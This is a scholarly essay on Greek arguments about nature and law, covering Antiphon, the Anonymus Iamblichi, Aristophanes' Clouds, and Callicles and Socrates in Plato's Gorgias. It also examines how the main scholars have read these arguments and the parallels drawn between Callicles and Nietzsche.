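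Anderson finds it "churlish" to insist that Antiphon spell out the advice. Antiphon's whole inquiry is about what benefits and harms us, and Greek moralists generally assumed that people would act on the answer. On this reading Antiphon favours calculated injustice, but not breaking the law at every opportunity. Some laws may not be hostile to nature. Crimes that nobody saw can also come out later, so a careful person might often obey even when alone.

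Ostwald agrees with Barnes that Antiphon does not simply side with nature against law, but thinks the attack on nomos is too fervent to come from a detached observer. He also notes a gap of at least five lines in the papyrus, just after Antiphon turns to the advantages that come from nature. Antiphon may have gone on to list the disadvantages.

Anderson seems right about how the argument would strike most Greek readers. Someone who wants to know how to live well, and learns that secret injustice is to their advantage, hardly needs to be told to practise it. But Antiphon's remarks about protection could also support reforming the law, which some scholars think he wanted. If the law is not worth obeying because it fails to protect the people who obey it, one can try to improve it instead of breaking it.

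Either way, he makes a version of the claim of self-interest, that injustice benefits whoever can get away with it. He does not make the claim of right, since someone who breaks the law in secret is unjust by his own definition. He also says nothing about the strong. His lawbreaker gets away with it because nobody is looking, which anyone can manage some of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise places Antiphon closer to Plato's Glaucon, who thinks that everyone has reason to cheat, than to Callicles, who divides people into strong and weak.

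### Nature on the side of equality

In the remaining passage, Antiphon appeals to nature for a very different purpose. He complains that we understand and respect the ways of nearby societies but not those of distant ones. In doing so, he says, "we have become barbarians in our relations with one another", because by nature we are all equally fitted to be barbarians or Greeks. His evidence is that we all breathe through the mouth and nostrils, laugh when we are glad and weep when we are in pain, hear sounds, see by daylight, work with our hands and walk on our feet.

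Before a new papyrus fragment was published in 1984, editors filled a gap in the text by having Antiphon complain that we honour people from noble families and not those from humble ones. Some readers therefore saw him as a champion of the lower classes. The new fragment suggests that he was contrasting foreign and familiar societies instead. Ostwald thinks Antiphon is criticising people who treat their own laws as absolute, not law itself.

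Hippias makes a similar argument in Plato's *Protagoras* (337c–d), where he calls nomos a tyrant while trying to stop a quarrel between Socrates and Protagoras. He tells the company that they are all kinsmen and fellow citizens by nature, because like is akin to like. His listeners are intellectuals from several cities, and he flatters them as the wisest of the Greeks, so he may mean only that wise men are kin to one another. Antiphon's evidence from noses and feet, by contrast, applies to everybody.

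Barnes is scornful of the argument that people deserve equal treatment because they are equal by nature, though he allows that Antiphon may never have made it. The fact that we all breathe the same way does not settle how we should treat one another. Anyone who argues from natural *superiority* to a right to rule must likewise explain how a fact about nature justifies treating people a certain way. Antiphon's observations still make that person's case harder, because it requires a natural difference between people that matters more than everything they have in common.

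### The roosters in the *Clouds*

Aristophanes makes fun of arguments like these in his comedy *Clouds*, first staged in 423 BCE. An old man named Strepsiades sends his son Pheidippides to Socrates' school to learn how to argue the family out of its debts. There a character called the Wrong Argument says that justice does not exist, because otherwise Zeus would have perished for chaining his father. It also tells the young man to follow the necessities of nature. If he is caught in adultery, he can tell the husband that even Zeus cannot resist women.

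Pheidippides comes home, quarrels with his father about Euripides and beats him. When Strepsiades protests that no law anywhere allows this, his son gives two answers. The first (1421–1424) is that a man like you and me originally made the law against it and persuaded people to accept it, so Pheidippides can make a new law that sons may beat their fathers in return.

Because people made the law, people can change it, but it does not follow that one person can do so on his own. By Pheidippides' own account, the first lawmaker had to persuade others, and Pheidippides had persuaded nobody when he started hitting his father.

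Pheidippides then argues that roosters and other animals fight their fathers, and that they differ from us only in not writing decrees (1427–1429). Strepsiades replies that if his son wants to copy roosters in everything, he should eat dung and sleep on a perch (1430–1431). Pheidippides can only say that this is not the same thing, and that Socrates would not think so either.

The father wins this exchange. Pheidippides wants to copy one thing that roosters do and not the others, so he needs a reason for choosing it. Without one, he can't answer his father's point about the dung. If his reason is that beating one's father is good for human beings, he has to argue for that directly, and what roosters do is irrelevant.

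Anderson defends a more limited use of animals. If someone condemns a practice because no creature behaves that way, an example from the animal world is a good reply. People have used such examples in recent times against the claim that homosexuality is unnatural. But the examples only remove an objection and cannot show that human beings ought to do what the animals do, so Callicles will need more than that when he appeals to animals.

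### The anonymous writer's case for law

One direct reply to this way of thinking survives only because the philosopher Iamblichus copied long extracts from it into a book of his own around 300 CE. He didn't name the author, so scholars call him the Anonymus Iamblichi. Horky (2020), in *Anonymus Iamblichi, On Excellence (Peri Aretēs)*, reviews the attempts to identify him. Friedrich Blass, who spotted the extracts in 1889, thought Antiphon wrote them, which nobody now believes. Others have suggested Protagoras, Hippias and Democritus. Most scholars date the work to about 400 BCE.

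The writer attacks people who think that power used for pleonexia is a virtue and that "obeying the laws is cowardice", as Wolfsdorf puts it in *The Anonymus Iamblichi* (2021). He argues that people were forced to come together because they could not survive alone, and that living together without law would have been even worse for them than living alone. He concludes that law and justice rule over human beings and that nature binds them firmly to us.

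Antiphon had called laws chains on nature. The anonymous writer also speaks of binding, but thinks that nature does the binding. He accepts that people invented their way of life without help from the gods, but denies that this makes law unnatural. People can live only in groups that have rules, so they need rules as much as food.

Anderson admires the argument but sees two limits to it. It shows that people need some system of laws, but not that they need any particular law, so it would be of little use to Strepsiades. It also does not show that each act of injustice harms the person who commits it, because one theft does not destroy a city, and the thief still benefits from the order that everyone else maintains.

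The writer's reply to the thief is that a good name is very hard to fake, because people are envious and suspicious and give credit for goodness only after watching someone for years. He also thinks a good name is worth more than a long life, which only ends in old age. This might deter a habitual cheat, but it has less force against someone who behaves well nearly all the time and steals only when he is sure that nobody will find out.

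### The man as hard as steel

The writer then imagines a man born with flesh that nobody could wound, free from disease and suffering, and as hard as adamant (a legendary metal, something like steel) in body and soul. The writer argues that even this man, who might seem able to live by pleonexia and ignore the law unpunished, would be safe only if he sided with law and justice and used his strength to support them. Otherwise everyone else would become his enemy out of respect for the law, and their numbers would defeat him by skill or force.

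Anderson doubts that a defender of justice would have invented so awkward a case, and suspects that the writer is answering someone else's argument. Lacore (1997), in *L'homme d'acier, ἀδαμάντινος ἀνήρ. De l'Anonyme de Jamblique à Platon*, finds it significant that the man of adamant also appears in Plato. If the reply works against him, it works even better against ordinary people, who are much easier to defeat.

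But this argument works only against injustice that people can see, because the citizens have to know what the man of adamant is doing before they can unite against him. Antiphon's lawbreaker makes sure that they don't know, and Plato's Glaucon later imagines a magic ring that makes such a man invisible.

The writer also argues that people are mistaken to attribute a tyrant's rise to his strength. A man of flesh and blood could never take law and justice away from a whole people by himself, he says, so he can take power only after the people have abandoned them. Horky reads the work as a defence of democracy, partly because it is so concerned with what benefits the many. Anderson replies that the argument would support any set of laws that kept a city going.

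### When the many win, and when they lose

The claim that the many would defeat the strong man is a prediction that depends on how his strength compares with the combined strength of those who oppose him. Suppose a city has 1,000 citizens, each with a strength of 1, and one man with a strength of 100. Suppose also that strengths add up and the stronger side wins. He can beat any 99 citizens together, but 101 of them, only about a tenth of the city, can beat him. Socrates will make much the same point to Callicles, that the many are together stronger than the one.

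But if the citizens come in 20 bands of 50 and he has time to recover between fights, he beats them all, because he never faces a strength of more than 50 at once.

They may also fail to come at all. Say that getting rid of him is worth 5 to each citizen, including those who stay at home. Fighting costs a citizen 1 if the rising succeeds and 10 if it fails. The results for any one citizen are then:

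| Number of others who fight | He fights | He stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| 99 or fewer | −10 | 0 |
| exactly 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 101 or more | 4 | 5 |

A citizen who cares only about his own gain, and knows how many others will fight, joins the rising only if exactly 100 others do, because with fewer it fails even if he joins and with more it succeeds without him. A city of such citizens could easily leave the strong man in power, although together they have ten times his strength.

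The anonymous writer's citizens do better because they act "through their respect for law" and not from calculation. Law can also change the calculation. If the city imposes a fine of 3 after a victory on everyone who stayed at home, staying at home while enough others fight is worth only 2, and fighting is worth 4. The fine makes no difference when too few turn out, because then there is no victory and nobody to collect it. Each citizen still has to trust that the others will come, and trust is the first benefit of lawfulness on the writer's list.

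The strong man can also win supporters. With 451 citizens on his side, their combined strength is 551 against 549. A newcomer with a strength of 1 would need 500 supporters, so being a hundred times stronger reduces the number the strong man needs by only 49. This supports what the writer says about tyrants, whose power comes mostly from the people who go along with them.

All of this changes if the gap in strength is large enough. With a strength of 2,000, the strong man defeats the entire city, however well organised it is and however much its citizens respect the law.

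### If someone really were unbeatable

The writer says that a man of adamant could not exist. The man he imagines cannot be wounded but is not unbeatable, since the writer thinks the crowd could overcome him. Perhaps they could trap him or wall him in.

Most of the reply fails against a man who has no punishment to fear. If he can also live perfectly well alone, the argument from human need does not apply to him. The argument from reputation is weaker too, because it depends on everyone growing old and dying. The writer says one could forgive a man for clinging to life if he would never age and would die only if somebody killed him.

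Such a man might still want to live near a lawful city, because he could take more from it than from a lawless one. The writer says that people who trust one another share their money, so even a little goes a long way, while people in a lawless city hoard it. But this gives such a man a reason to keep everyone else obedient, not to obey the law himself. Like Antiphon's lawbreaker, he does best when other people keep the rules, though unlike the lawbreaker he has no need to hide.

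Breaking the law and taking more than his share may therefore be in the interest of a man too strong to punish, at least for his safety and wealth, but it does not follow that he has a right to do so. His actions would still be unjust as both Antiphon and the anonymous writer understand injustice, and his victims would lose just as much as if he were weak enough to punish.

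## Callicles: nature gives the superior a right to more

Callicles thinks someone like the anonymous writer's man of adamant would be right to take more than his share, a view nobody in that treatise holds. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates questions Gorgias, who is staying at Callicles' house, then Gorgias' young pupil Polus, and finally Callicles. Callicles thinks the first two lost because they were too embarrassed to say what they believed.

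### What Polus gave away

Polus thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but he admits that doing wrong is uglier (474c). The Greek word for "ugly", *aischron*, also means "shameful". Socrates builds an argument on this admission:

1. Doing wrong is uglier than suffering it.
2. If one thing is uglier than another, it is more painful, more harmful or both.
3. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
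4. So doing wrong is more harmful than suffering it.

Socrates then concludes that a wrongdoer should hurry to the judge as a sick man goes to the doctor, and should use his skill in speaking to accuse himself and his family. Anyone who wants to harm an enemy should help him escape punishment and, if possible, live forever in his wickedness. Callicles asks whether Socrates is joking. He says that if Socrates is serious, human life is upside down and we are all doing the opposite of what we should.

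Callicles says Polus' mistake was to admit that doing wrong is uglier than suffering it. In his view, Polus was ashamed to say what he thought, just as Gorgias had been ashamed to say that he would not teach his pupils justice. Callicles thinks doing wrong is uglier only by convention, and that suffering wrong is uglier by nature, because it is worse and only a slave would put up with it. Callicles accuses Socrates of tricking people by getting them to agree to something in the conventional sense and then arguing as though they had meant it in the natural sense.

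This is a good objection. On Callicles' view, "doing wrong is uglier" is true only if "uglier" means that people condemn it more, and "uglier things are more painful or harmful" is true only if "uglier" describes what things are really like. No single meaning makes both statements true, so the conclusion does not follow. The objection holds whether Polus was ashamed or simply believed what most people believe. But it requires a natural standard that conflicts with the conventional one, and Callicles must next show that there is one.

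### The weak and the lion

Callicles supposes that the weak, who are the majority, make the laws (483b). They make laws, and praise and blame people, with their own interests in mind. They fear anyone who can get more than they have, so they call pleonexia (taking more than one's share) ugly and unjust. Since they are inferior, he says, they are happy with equal shares.

This is a version of the debunking claim that justice is a device serving somebody's interest. Rachel Barney suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it fits democracies best. In cities ruled by a few rich men, the majority did not write the laws, but stealing from a neighbour was still a crime. Even in a democracy, a law is not unjust just because it serves the weak. A law against assault, for example, does most for people who cannot fight.

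Callicles also has to explain how the weak control the strong. He says that "we" take the best and strongest in childhood, like lion cubs, and put them under a spell by telling them that equal shares are fine and just. The strong obey because they believe what they learned as children. But one day, he predicts, a man with a strong enough nature will break free and trample on all the laws that are against nature. The slave will turn out to be our master, and "there dawns the full light of natural justice" (484a–b).

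Callicles counts himself among the tamers by saying "we", although he is plainly on the lion's side. Socrates has just teased him for changing his mind whenever the Athenian assembly disagrees with him. Whitlock's *The Rhetoric of Tyranny* (2016) points out that if Callicles wants power in democratic Athens, he will have to become the mouthpiece of people he hates.

### The argument from nature

Callicles appeals to nature to show that equality is only a convention. He says it is clear from nature that it is just for the better to have more than the worse, and the abler more than the less able, both among the other animals and among whole cities and races (483d). He asks what right Xerxes had to invade Greece, or his father Darius to invade Scythia, and answers that they were following nature, and even the "law of nature", though perhaps not the law that we make.

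Barney sets the argument out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Observing nature can show us what natural justice is.
2. The places to observe nature are those where moral conventions have no hold, namely among animals and between states.
3. What we observe there is that the strong dominate and exploit the weak.
4. So natural justice is for the strong to rule the weak and have more than they do.

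The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. The first premise is that natural justice requires whatever pattern we find in nature when we look in the right places. The second is that the right places are the animal world and the relations between states, and the third is that the strong dominate the weak there. It follows that natural justice requires the strong to dominate the weak.

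But Callicles' appeal to animals has the same problem as Pheidippides' appeal to roosters. Many animals feed their young until they can look after themselves, so by his reasoning natural justice requires parents to feed their children.

Modern readers will probably object most to the premise that nature shows us what is just, because it derives what ought to happen from what does happen. But Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics all argued this way, and Socrates objects instead that Callicles has misunderstood nature.

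Animals and states are also doubtful evidence about human nature. If the anonymous writer was right that human beings cannot live without law, we will not learn much about it by looking where there is no law. States also have conventions. Greek cities swore treaties and complained when others broke them. Xerxes was king by Persian custom, and he would have had no army if his subjects had not obeyed him.

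Xerxes and Darius are also odd examples because both invasions failed. The Scythians kept retreating until Darius gave up. The Greeks defeated Xerxes' fleet at Salamis in 480 BCE and the army he left behind at Plataea a year later. Barney finds it unclear why these expeditions should still count as the strong exercising natural justice. If the Greeks won because they were stronger, by Callicles' own rule they were entitled to more, and Xerxes was an inferior trying to rob his superiors.

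Callicles could easily have found better examples, such as the Persian conquest of Lydia, so this mistake does not refute him. But it shows that he has not decided whether strength means having the larger army, as Xerxes did, or winning, as the Greeks did.

### The "law of nature" and Pindar's poem

Like the envoys at Melos, Callicles speaks of a law of nature, although he has just said that law and nature are mostly opposed. Dodds, whom Whitlock quotes, distinguishes this law from Stoic natural law and from the laws of modern science, which are observed regularities. Callicles means a rule of conduct, based on an analogy with how things behave in nature. People can break it, unlike the envoys' law.

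Callicles then quotes the poet Pindar, who wrote that nomos, the king of all mortals and immortals, makes the most violent deed just. Pindar's example is Heracles, who drove off the cattle of the monster Geryon without paying for them. Callicles admits that he does not know the poem well, but takes it to mean that the possessions of the inferior belong by nature to the superior.

It is far from clear that Pindar meant this. Stefou (2015), in *ΝΟΜΟΣ Ο ΠAΝΤΩΝ ΒΑΣΙΛΕΥΣ*, reviews a long debate in which scholars have taken Pindar's nomos to be fate, the will of Zeus, or custom. If it is custom, the poem counts against Callicles, because it gives convention the power to make violence just, and he claims convention has no real authority. If it is the will of Zeus, Heracles was in the right because a god approved, not because he was stronger than Geryon.

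The poem also has Heracles drive the cattle to the gate of Eurystheus, the king he had to work for. Callicles leaves out this detail, which shows the strongest man in Greek legend stealing for a weaker one.

The best manuscripts of the *Gorgias* swap two of Pindar's words, so that nomos does violence to what is most just. Some scholars think Plato made the change deliberately, which would make it a joke at Callicles' expense. Most, including Stefou, think a copyist mixed up the words.

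### Philosophy is for the young

In the rest of the speech, its longest part, Callicles attacks philosophy (484c–486d). He thinks young people should study some philosophy, and that a boy who never does will not amount to much. But a grown man who keeps at it reminds him of one who lisps. Lisping is charming in a small child, but he thinks the man needs a whipping. He says such men never learn the laws of their city, how to talk in business dealings, or what other people enjoy, and that they spend their lives whispering in a corner with three or four boys.

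Callicles warns Socrates that anyone could drag him off to prison on a false charge. Socrates would stand there dizzy, with his mouth open, and would die if his accuser asked for the death penalty. Plato wrote this after an Athenian court had condemned Socrates to death in 399 BCE.

This is more than an insult, because Callicles has already said that a man who cannot protect himself or the people he cares about would be better off dead. He thinks philosophy weakens people with great natural gifts. He admires the man who tramples on the city's laws, but he can consistently want Socrates to learn them, because someone who wants power in a city needs to know its laws, whatever he thinks of them.

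Callicles also quotes Euripides to suggest that people praise whatever they are good at as a way of praising themselves. Barney takes him to mean that Socrates' opinions merely express his way of life, and that philosophy may hide some truths from philosophers. Socrates could hardly disprove this by argument, since Callicles is questioning whether argument is the way to find out. But the same suspicion applies to ambitious young politicians who praise politics.

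### The man with the largest appetites

After the speech, Socrates asks who "the superior" are. Callicles first says that the superior, the better and the stronger are all the same (488d). Under questioning he redefines them as the wiser, and finally as men who understand the affairs of the city and are brave enough to carry out their plans without "softness of soul" (491b). These men, he says, should rule and have more than others. He has more trouble saying what they should have more of. When Socrates asks whether the best weaver should have the biggest coat, and the shoemaker the most shoes, Callicles tells him he is talking nonsense.

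Socrates then asks whether these men should also rule themselves, that is, control their desires. Callicles replies that anyone who wants to live rightly should let his appetites grow as large as possible, and be brave and intelligent enough to satisfy them all (491e–492a). If the happiest people were those who wanted nothing, he says, stones and corpses would be extremely happy. In his view, most people cannot live as he recommends and are ashamed of this, so they call such a life disgraceful and praise self-control.

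Callicles thinks nothing could be worse than self-control and justice for a king's son or a man able to seize absolute power. Such a man, if he were just, could not give more to his friends than to his enemies, even in a city he ruled. Callicles says that "luxury and licentiousness and liberty", when backed by force, are virtue and happiness, and that everything else is nonsense that people have agreed on against nature (492c).

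Callicles therefore keeps two traditional virtues, courage and intelligence, and rejects self-control. Barney points out that Callicles could have redefined the virtue of justice as living by natural justice, but does not. He uses "just" for an arrangement in which the superior have more, not for a quality of the superior man.

Knoll (2021) argues in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law* that Callicles values courage and intelligence only as means to pleasure. Barney thinks Callicles admires these virtues for themselves and cares less about pleasure than about living intensely and on a grand scale. The order of the conversation favours Barney's reading, since Callicles calls the superior brave and intelligent before he mentions satisfying appetites.

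Knoll also calls Callicles an egoist, someone who thinks that people always pursue their own interest and ought to. This seems too simple, because Callicles wants a man to be able to protect the people he cares for and to give more to his friends. An egoist might want friends because they are useful, but Callicles talks as though failing them were a disgrace.

### Sophist, hero or aristocrat?

Although Callicles despises the sophists, many readers have taken him for a radical one. He relies on the contrast between nature and convention, and Gorgias is his guest. Knoll thinks Callicles studied with Gorgias, who says in a surviving speech that the stronger naturally rule the weaker. McCornack, in *Socratic Callicles, Calliclean Socrates*, plays down the connection and notes that Callicles calls Gorgias his guest, not his friend. Even if Callicles studied with Gorgias, this would explain only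 part of his position. Dodds finds that Callicles also goes beyond anything Antiphon and Hippias are known to have held.

Barney traces both Callicles' favourite virtues and his demand for a larger share to Homer, whose best warriors expect the best cut of meat after a battle. This reading also explains why Callicles cares so much about helping friends.

But Homer's heroes have to earn their larger share. In the twelfth book of the *Iliad*, the Lycian leader Sarpedon tells his cousin Glaucus that their people give them the best seats, meat and wine, so they must stand in the front line. Callicles' superior man owes nothing in return for his larger share. The Lycians also give their leaders these things willingly, whereas Heracles took Geryon's cattle.

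Knoll reads Callicles as an aristocratic critic of democracy who is closer to Plato than most readers think. He thinks Callicles defends a natural right of the *better*, rather than of the stronger as scholars usually say, because Callicles ends up defining the superior by their courage and intelligence. Plato also believed that a few people of outstanding virtue should rule the many. McCornack likewise argues that Socrates and Callicles share a low opinion of democracy, and takes seriously that they call each other friends. Dodds suspected that Callicles represents what Plato might have become if he had never met Socrates.

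Knoll considers the resemblance limited, because Plato's rulers must also have self-control and justice, and they rule for the common good. Callicles' rulers rule for their own benefit, and the lion who breaks free becomes a tyrant.

Knoll is right that Callicles does not think physical strength gives anyone a right to rule. When Socrates points out that the many are stronger than the one, Callicles asks whether Socrates thinks that whatever a crowd of slaves decides is law because they are physically strong (489c). But he always holds that the better man has to be able to take what he wants. His examples are conquerors and a cattle thief, and even at the end he says that luxury is virtue only if it is backed by force. A brave and intelligent man who kept losing would be a problem for Callicles' view, because such a man would deserve to rule and yet, like Socrates in court, be unable to defend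 himself.

### Nietzsche's debt to Callicles

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) also thought that the morality of equality served the weak. In his edition of the *Gorgias*, Dodds argued that Callicles, whom he called "the anti-Plato in Plato", had partly inspired some of Nietzsche's most notorious doctrines. He compared Callicles' lion with Nietzsche's "blond beast", a predatory noble in *On the Genealogy of Morality*. He also compared Callicles' weak majority, who preach equality, with the resentful people who, according to Nietzsche, invented a "slave morality" that condemns the strong as evil.

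Ferro, in *Nietzsche, Callicles and the Will to Power*, credits Adolf Menzel with first noticing the similarity between Callicles and Nietzsche, and finds it puzzling that Nietzsche, who knew Plato's work well, never refers to Callicles. Whitlock agrees that the name does not appear in Nietzsche's published works, but reports that Nietzsche made Callicles the spokesman of the sophists in his lectures on Plato. If so, Nietzsche had certainly thought about the speech, though this does not prove that he took his ideas from it.

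東谷 (2020), in *E・R・ドッズ「ソクラテス、カリクレス、ニーチェ」再考*, rejects Dodds' view altogether, arguing that Callicles and Nietzsche use similar words for different ideas. On this reading, Nietzsche did not side with nature against convention, and his "will to power" was not a rule for people to live by. Ferro adds that Nietzsche looked down on every philosophy that measures the value of things by pleasure and pain, which would include the one Callicles defends to Socrates.

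Callicles and Nietzsche differ over what should replace ordinary morality, but their explanations of where it came from are much closer. Callicles says that people who cannot satisfy their desires praise self-control and justice to hide their weakness (492a), and Nietzsche's account of slave morality also begins with people too weak to get what they want.

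## Plato's answers to Callicles

Callicles says the weak invented ordinary justice, and Socrates never really disputes this. Instead, he attacks Callicles' own ideal, beginning by asking whom he means by "the superior". Decades later, Plato answered a similar view at greater length in his last dialogue, the *Laws*.

### The many are stronger than the one

Callicles at first uses "superior", "better" and "stronger" for the same people. Socrates takes him at his word (488d–489b):

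1. The stronger are the better.
2. The many are by nature stronger than the one man whom their laws hold down.
3. So the many are the better.
4. The rules of the better are fine by nature.
5. The many have a rule that equal shares are just and that doing wrong is uglier than suffering it.
6. So equality is just by nature as well as by convention.

In Plato's text Callicles grants every premise, then complains that Socrates is hunting for slips of the tongue.

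The premise about rules goes beyond Callicles' speech. He had said that the superior should have more, not that whatever they lay down is right. By his original principle, if the many are superior, they should have more than the gifted few, and in settling for equal shares they take less than they are entitled to by nature. This is even worse for Callicles, because the gifted man he compares to a lion would then have no grounds to object to equal shares.

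Callicles could have accepted that right belongs to whoever is winning. The laws of the many would then be just by nature for as long as they held, and the lion's rule would become just once he broke free. This is the plainest form of "might makes right", and it is consistent. But Callicles also holds that the many wrong their betters by taming them, which can't be true if successful taming is just.

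The argument works against anyone who equates strength with merit and also objects to what the strong majority does. It does not show that Socrates thinks majorities are right. A moment later, Socrates says he never supposed that Callicles thought two men were better than one, or that Callicles' slaves were better than Callicles, because they were stronger (489d).

### More of what?

Callicles now defines the superior as the wiser. Socrates suggests that one wise man is often superior to ten thousand fools, and should rule them and have more than they do. Callicles agrees that this is his view (490a).

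Socrates then asks Callicles to imagine a group of strong and weak people with a common supply of food and drink. One of them is a doctor, who knows more about food than the rest, so it makes sense to let him hand it out. But if he also eats the most, he will suffer for it. He should have more than some and less than others, and if he has the weakest body he should get the smallest share, although he is the best man there. Similarly, the farmer who knows most about land has no claim to the most seed.

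Callicles is disgusted by the talk of cooks and cobblers, but the example of the doctor is a serious problem for him. Callicles has been treating "the able should rule" and "rulers should have more" as one claim. The doctor's knowledge is a reason to put him in charge of the food, but it is also how he knows not to take extra.

Callicles might reply that the larger share is a ruler's pay. People pay doctors, and a city might do well to pay good rulers handsomely. But then the ruler's share depends on what he does for the ruled, and Callicles' superior man owes them nothing. Callicles might instead claim only that the superior should have more power. Then "having more" just means ruling, and he has no argument for taking other people's property, as Heracles took Geryon's cattle.

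Socrates has shown that rulers' ability alone does not establish that they should have more, though he has not proved that they should not. Callicles offers no other reason why they should, but he does say what they should have more of, namely the satisfaction of very large appetites.

### The leaking jars

Socrates tries to turn Callicles away from a life of unrestrained desire with two stories (493a–494a). In the first, which he credits to some clever Sicilian or Italian, the desiring part of a foolish person's soul is a leaky jar, and in Hades the foolish carry water to it in a sieve. Socrates admits this is close to absurd.

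The other story is about two men who each own many jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he can stop worrying. The other man's jars leak, and he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer terribly. Socrates asks which of them is happier.

Callicles isn't persuaded. He says the man with full jars no longer feels joy or pain and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flowing in. Socrates answers that a large inflow needs large holes, and compares the life Callicles wants to that of a plover, a bird said to excrete as fast as it eats.

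Callicles' reply is reasonable. The story assumes that the point of filling a jar is to have a full one, while Callicles enjoys the pouring. It also makes the supplies scarce and the work hard, which is true for most people but not for a king's son, who can have others fill his jars.

The story does raise a problem for Callicles, who asked how anyone could be happy while he is a slave to anybody at all (491e). The man with leaking jars has to keep pouring whether he likes it or not. Callicles could answer that a man's own desires are not a master. But he calls the law a master that a powerful man would be foolish to impose on himself (492b). Since a man can break the law but can't get rid of his thirst, it is hard to see why the law would enslave him more.

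Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching all his life. Callicles says yes. When Socrates moves on to the life of the *kinaidos*, a man who takes the passive part in sex with other men, Callicles says Socrates should be ashamed of bringing it up. Callicles then says that the pleasant and the good are the same, but only to keep his statements consistent (495a).

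Jenks (2007), in *The Sounds of Silence*, reports that scholars disagree about whether Callicles sincerely holds hedonism, the view that pleasure is the good. John Beversluis thinks Socrates has pushed him into a position he doesn't hold, while Jenks thinks Callicles would not be Callicles without it. Charles Kahn thinks Socrates' example of the *kinaidos* is enough to refute Callicles, because Greeks assumed such men were prostitutes and denied them the rights of citizens. But as Jenks points out, a pleasure that ends a man's political career may still be a good pleasure. Callicles' embarrassment shows that he has standards besides pleasure, but it doesn't show that those standards are correct.

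### Drinking when thirsty

Socrates next argues directly that pleasure is not the good (495e–497d):

1. Nobody fares well and badly at the same time, just as nobody's eyes are healthy and diseased at the same time.
2. Someone who drinks when thirsty feels pleasure and pain at the same time.
3. So feeling pleasure is not faring well, and feeling pain is not faring badly.

He adds that the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking stop together, whereas good and bad do not.

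Terence Irwin objects that people can be well off in some ways and badly off in others. Jenks answers that this changes the subject. Someone with money but no friends is well off and badly off in different respects, while the drinker's pleasure and pain are both physical and in the same place. Beversluis objects that relief always comes a little after the remedy, as it does with aspirin. Jenks replies that someone who jumps into a swimming pool on a hot day feels relief at once. Aristotle pointed out that some pleasures, such as a nice smell, relieve no pain. Jenks thinks this doesn't matter, because the argument needs only some pleasures that overlap with pains.

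Jenks considers the argument a success, but a hedonist has a simple reply. If the drinker's pleasure is worth 5 and his remaining thirst −3, he has something good and something bad at once, and on balance he is 2 better off than if he felt nothing. He can't be both well off and badly off on balance, but he also can't have both more pleasure than pain and more pain than pleasure. The argument seems to work only because its first premise is about a person's overall condition, while its second is about the separate parts of that condition.

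Plato himself may not have been satisfied with his answer to Callicles. In the *Phaedo*, as Jenks notes, Socrates rubs his leg after his jailers take off the chain, and remarks that a man never feels pleasure and pain at the same time, though whoever catches one nearly always gets the other.

### Cowards and fools

The last argument of this group (497d–499b) uses two things Callicles believes against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

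1. Pleasure is the good.
2. Good people are good because good things are present in them.
3. Good people are the intelligent and brave.
4. Fools and cowards sometimes feel as much pleasure as the intelligent and brave, or more.
5. So bad people are sometimes as good as good people, or better.

On the claim about cowards, Socrates asks how cowards and brave men feel when an enemy army withdraws. Callicles says that both are delighted, and allows that the cowards may be more so.

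The weakest premise seems to be that the presence of good things makes a man good. A man can have plenty of good things, such as money, without being a good man. A hedonist could therefore say that the happy coward is well off without calling him good. But Callicles cannot say this, because for him a life of luxury is both virtue and happiness (492c). If the same thing makes a man virtuous and happy, the coward who enjoys himself more is the better man.

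Callicles could also say that courage is good because it brings more pleasure in the long run. His view that cowards also feel more pain when the enemy advances gives this defence some support. Suppose a coward suffers 8 during the advance and enjoys 8 during the retreat, while a brave man suffers 2 and enjoys 5. The coward's net pleasure is 0 and the brave man's is 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courage probably doesn't bring more pleasure in general, because cowards had a good chance of outliving brave men in a world as full of war as ancient Greece. The encyclopedia also describes this defence as untrue to Callicles' admiration for brave men.

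Callicles replies that he was joking and that of course everybody thinks some pleasures are better than others, which gives up hedonism. Jenks says most commentators think the argument defeats Callicles but not hedonism, because a hedonist who doesn't admire courage can say that a better pleasure is simply a bigger one. Jenks calls this the "Benthamite" escape, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and thinks the argument about thirst has already ruled it out. If that argument fails, the escape is still available, but not to someone who looks down on cowards however much they enjoy themselves.

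None of this addresses natural justice directly. Someone could drop the hedonism and still say that brave and intelligent men should have more honour, or more freedom to carry out great projects. The pleasures of cowards would then be irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds that Socrates' arguments count only against Callicles' account of the virtues and his hedonism, and leaves open whether his view of natural justice depends on them.

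Admitting that some pleasures are harmful still weakens Callicles' position, because he then has to agree that it takes skill to tell which ones (500a). His superior man has the courage and intelligence to get whatever he wants, but Callicles does not describe him as knowing what is worth wanting.

### Order and geometry

Socrates says this knowledge is knowledge of order. Builders and shipwrights fit each part to the others until the whole is well arranged, and doctors and trainers do the same for bodies. Order in a body is health, he says, and order in a soul is lawfulness, which means justice and self-control (503e–504d).

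By this time Callicles has stopped co-operating. He says he has been answering only to please Gorgias, and tells Socrates to finish by himself. So Socrates asks and answers his own questions (506c–507c):

1. A thing is good when it has the order proper to it.
2. A soul with its proper order is self-controlled.
3. A self-controlled person does what is fitting towards gods and human beings, and so is pious and just. He also faces what he ought to face, and so is brave.
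4. Such a person is completely good and does well whatever he does.
5. Whoever does well is happy.

A more stubborn opponent would have objected to this argument. A tyrant who gives up sleep, friends and wine to get an empire has a very orderly soul, and it isn't obvious why that order is not the proper one. "Doing well" is also ambiguous, in Greek as in English, between acting well and having things go well, and Callicles has no reason to grant that things go well for whoever acts well. In the *Republic* Plato tries to give a better answer by dividing the soul into parts.

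Socrates then argues that a man who lets his desires run loose lives like a robber and cannot be a friend to any human being or god, because he cannot share anything with them. Wise men, he says, claim that friendship, orderliness, self-control and justice hold together heaven and earth, gods and men, which is why they call the universe a *kosmos*, or order. He tells Callicles that he has missed this, and the great power of "geometrical equality" among gods and men, because he neglects geometry (507e–508a).

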